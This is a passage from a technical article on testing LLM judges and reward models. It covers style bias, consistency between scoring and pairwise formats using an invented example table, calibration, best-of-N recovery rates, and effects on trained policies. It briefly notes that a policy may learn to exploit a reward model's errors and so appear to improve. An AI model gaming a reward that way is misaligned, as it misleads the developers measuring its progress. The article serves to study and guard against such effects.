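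Joint training beat merging here, the reverse of what Kim and colleagues found for Prometheus 2. Zangooei and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Merging helps when two judges make unrelated errors that partly cancel, which is more likely if they learned from separate datasets. Here the pairs came from the same labelled answers, so the judges' errors cancelled less, and the merged judge was worse than the one trained on single answers alone. The 2.5-point gain from joint training may come partly from the new answers rather than the comparisons. Each new answer had a known label, so a fairer baseline would also train on them as single examples.

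### Bias in each format

A judge can be accurate on ordinary pairs and still have a style bias that a policy will later exploit. In the rewriting experiment by Tripathi and colleagues, the flip rates were nearly the same for assertive, wordy and flattering rewrites, from 34.9% to 35.5% for comparisons and from 9.0% to 9.7% for scores. This suggests that some flips come from changing the text at all, rather than from a bias toward a particular style. A developer who repeats the test should add a neutral paraphrase and subtract its flip rate from the others.

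A second experiment avoids this problem because it has a right answer. The team paired a response that followed three formatting instructions with one that broke one, two or all three. Two judges of about 70 billion parameters usually favored the correct response, both in comparisons and with scores. When the team made the worse response more assertive, accuracy dropped sharply in comparisons, especially if that response broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed with scores.

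The same bias can distort a ranking of models. Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in a test more assertive and ranked all the models again. The three rose considerably when the judges compared answers directly, but the shifts were smaller when the judges gave scores. These judges were language models with instructions and no special training, so a trained judge needs its own test.

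A judge that reads a whole list can also be biased by the other answers on it, which can't happen when each answer is scored separately. When two Llama 3 models ranked three answers, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases. The effect was larger when the replaced answer came first.

### A consistency test on eight pairs

The third test compares the judge's two formats and needs no human labels. The example below includes human choices only to show how consistency differs from accuracy. All the values are invented.

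| Pair | Separate scores, A and B | Winner, A shown first | Winner, B shown first | Human choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 and 6 | A | A | A |
| 2 | 7 and 7 | A | A | A |
| 3 | 6 and 7 | B | B | B |
| 4 | 9 and 8 | A | B | A |
| 5 | 5 and 7 | A | A | A |
| 6 | 8 and 5 | A | A | B |
| 7 | 7 and 7 | A | B | B |
| 8 | 6 and 8 | B | B | B |

When scoring, the judge gets four pairs right and two wrong (5 and 6), and ties on two (2 and 7). When comparing, it gets five right and one wrong (6), and its verdict changes with the order of the responses on two (4 and 7). If ties and changed verdicts each get half credit, accuracy is 5/8 = 62.5% for scoring and 6/8 = 75% for comparing.

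For consistency, the developer sorts the pairs into four groups:

- Both formats name the same winner in pairs 1, 3, 6 and 8.
- Both formats tie in pair 7.
- Only one format ties in pairs 2 and 4.
- The formats name opposite winners in pair 5.

If only exact matches count, consistency is 5/8 = 62.5%. With half credit for pairs where only one format gives a tie, it is 75%. Among the five pairs with a winner in both formats, it is 80%. Published figures use different rules, so the four counts are more useful than any one percentage. They also help identify what to fix. Many pairs with a tie in one format suggest that the scores are too coarse or the verdicts depend on the order, while many opposite winners suggest that the two sets of instructions have different requirements.

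High consistency between formats doesn't show that a judge is accurate. In pair 6, both formats give the wrong answer. A judge that always preferred the longer answer would also be perfectly consistent.

A low consistency figure can also look worse than it is. Brocai and Becker argue that close pairs account for most of the overall inconsistency rate, although they often matter least for recovering a ranking. Reporting consistency separately for pairs with close and distant human scores avoids this problem. Close pairs deserve more weight in reinforcement learning than when ranking models.

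None of these results depends on the level of the scores, which matters for fixed thresholds and needs a test of its own.

### Calibration across prompts

Testing the level of the judge's scores requires human scores on many different prompts. The developer groups answers by the judge's score and checks the average human score in each group, first overall and then by type of prompt. If answers the judge scores 7 get an average human score of 3.2 on chat prompts but 2.1 on code prompts, a single threshold will accept much weaker answers on code prompts. The developer can also choose a threshold on half of the prompts, apply it to the other half, and compare the human scores of the accepted answers in the two halves.

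The best HelpSteer2-Preference model fails at an earlier point because its rewards are no longer on the 0-to-4 scale it learned in the first stage of training. Its rewards for RewardBench responses ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Wang and colleagues show rewards only for the model with extrapolated weights, so it is unclear how much of the drift came from the second stage and how much from the extrapolation, which enlarged that stage's weight changes by half.

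They also report that a response with a reward of −15 was as likely to be chosen as rejected, and conclude that a reward is meaningful only relative to the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The conclusion is right for a Bradley-Terry model, but the observation is weak evidence for it. A well-calibrated model can also have a level at which chosen and rejected responses are equally common. On a 0-to-4 scale it might be 2.5, since a response of that quality beats a 1 and loses to a 4. It would be stronger evidence if responses to different prompts all had a reward of −15 but received widely different human scores.

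A single correlation with human scores is not a good test of calibration either, because it mixes the ability to tell which prompts received good answers with the ability to tell which answer to a prompt is best. Landesberg splits every score into the prompt's average and the answer's deviation from it. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 between the deviations. Most of the variance lay between prompts (74% for GPT-5 and 81% for the reference), so these figures imply a correlation of about 0.53 between the prompts' averages. GPT-5 was therefore better at the first task than the second. A scalar model trained only on comparisons within prompts may well be better at the second.

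### Best-of-N

For best-of-N, what matters most is which answer the judge puts first. Landesberg measures the result with a recovery rate:

recovery = (quality of picked answers − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

In one of his examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random pick averages 0.7425. A judge that ties all four has a recovery of 0%. A judge that puts the second-best answer first has a recovery of (0.70 − 0.7425)/(0.90 − 0.7425) = −27%, although it may have ordered five of the six pairs correctly. A judge can therefore be accurate on pairs and still be poor at selecting the best answer.

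GPT-5's single scores recovered 21.0% of the possible gain and identified the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Recalibrating five other judges' scores with an order-preserving function raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, as expected. From the GPT-5 results, Landesberg estimates that recovering half the possible gain requires a within-prompt correlation of about 0.42.

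The choice of candidate answers matters as much as the choice of measure. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised recovery from 21.0% to 67.2% with the same judge. In a pilot where all the answers came from one model, as they usually do in practice, recovery was only 2.2% despite an overall correlation of 0.70. The pilot had only 24 prompts, so the exact figure means little, but the result is a reason not to test judges on answers from models of very different ability.

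A judge that does well on pairs may not do well on larger groups. When GPT-5 compared answers two at a time, it recovered 61.2% of the possible gain, against 21.1% when it scored the answers in the same pairs. But in a stricter test with four answers, GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini both did worse when they compared every pair than when they scored each answer. The developer should therefore test the complete selection method, with the value of N and the tie-breaking rule planned for actual use.

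### The resulting policy

The last test is to train a policy against the judge, which can reveal errors that no fixed set of answers contains. Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the outcome. An older NVIDIA regression model scored 88.8% on RewardBench. When Wang and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with PPO, the policy's score fell from 55.7 to 49.3 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, though it rose from 8.22 to 8.71 on MT-Bench, an easier test of conversation. Their new reward model scored 94.1% on RewardBench and, with the same algorithm, raised the Arena Hard score to 58.6.

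The algorithm made a larger difference than the reward model. With the new reward model and REINFORCE instead of PPO, the policy reached 85.0 on Arena Hard. A fair comparison between judges therefore needs the same starting policy, algorithm, prompts and number of steps, and a result from one algorithm may not hold for another. The developer should also track answer length. The REINFORCE policy's answers were 27% longer than the original model's, although its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, also rose from 38.1% to 57.6%.

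ReinDriveGen illustrates two problems to avoid. Zhang and colleagues trained one video generator with each of their image models, and their example images look better with the model that read pairs, but they give no measurements for this comparison. Their chart of progress during training also uses the same model that supplied the rewards, so a generator that had learned to exploit that model's errors would appear to improve too. The final judgment should come from people or a judge with different training data.

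The experiment also changed both the judge's format and the spread of the rewards at once. One generator received each video's separate score as its reward, while the other received the share of rival videos that each video beat, which spreads the rewards more widely. Counting how many rivals each video outscores turns separate scores into the same kind of win rate, with no further model calls. Training a third generator on those win rates would show whether the improvement came from reading two images together or only from the wider spread.
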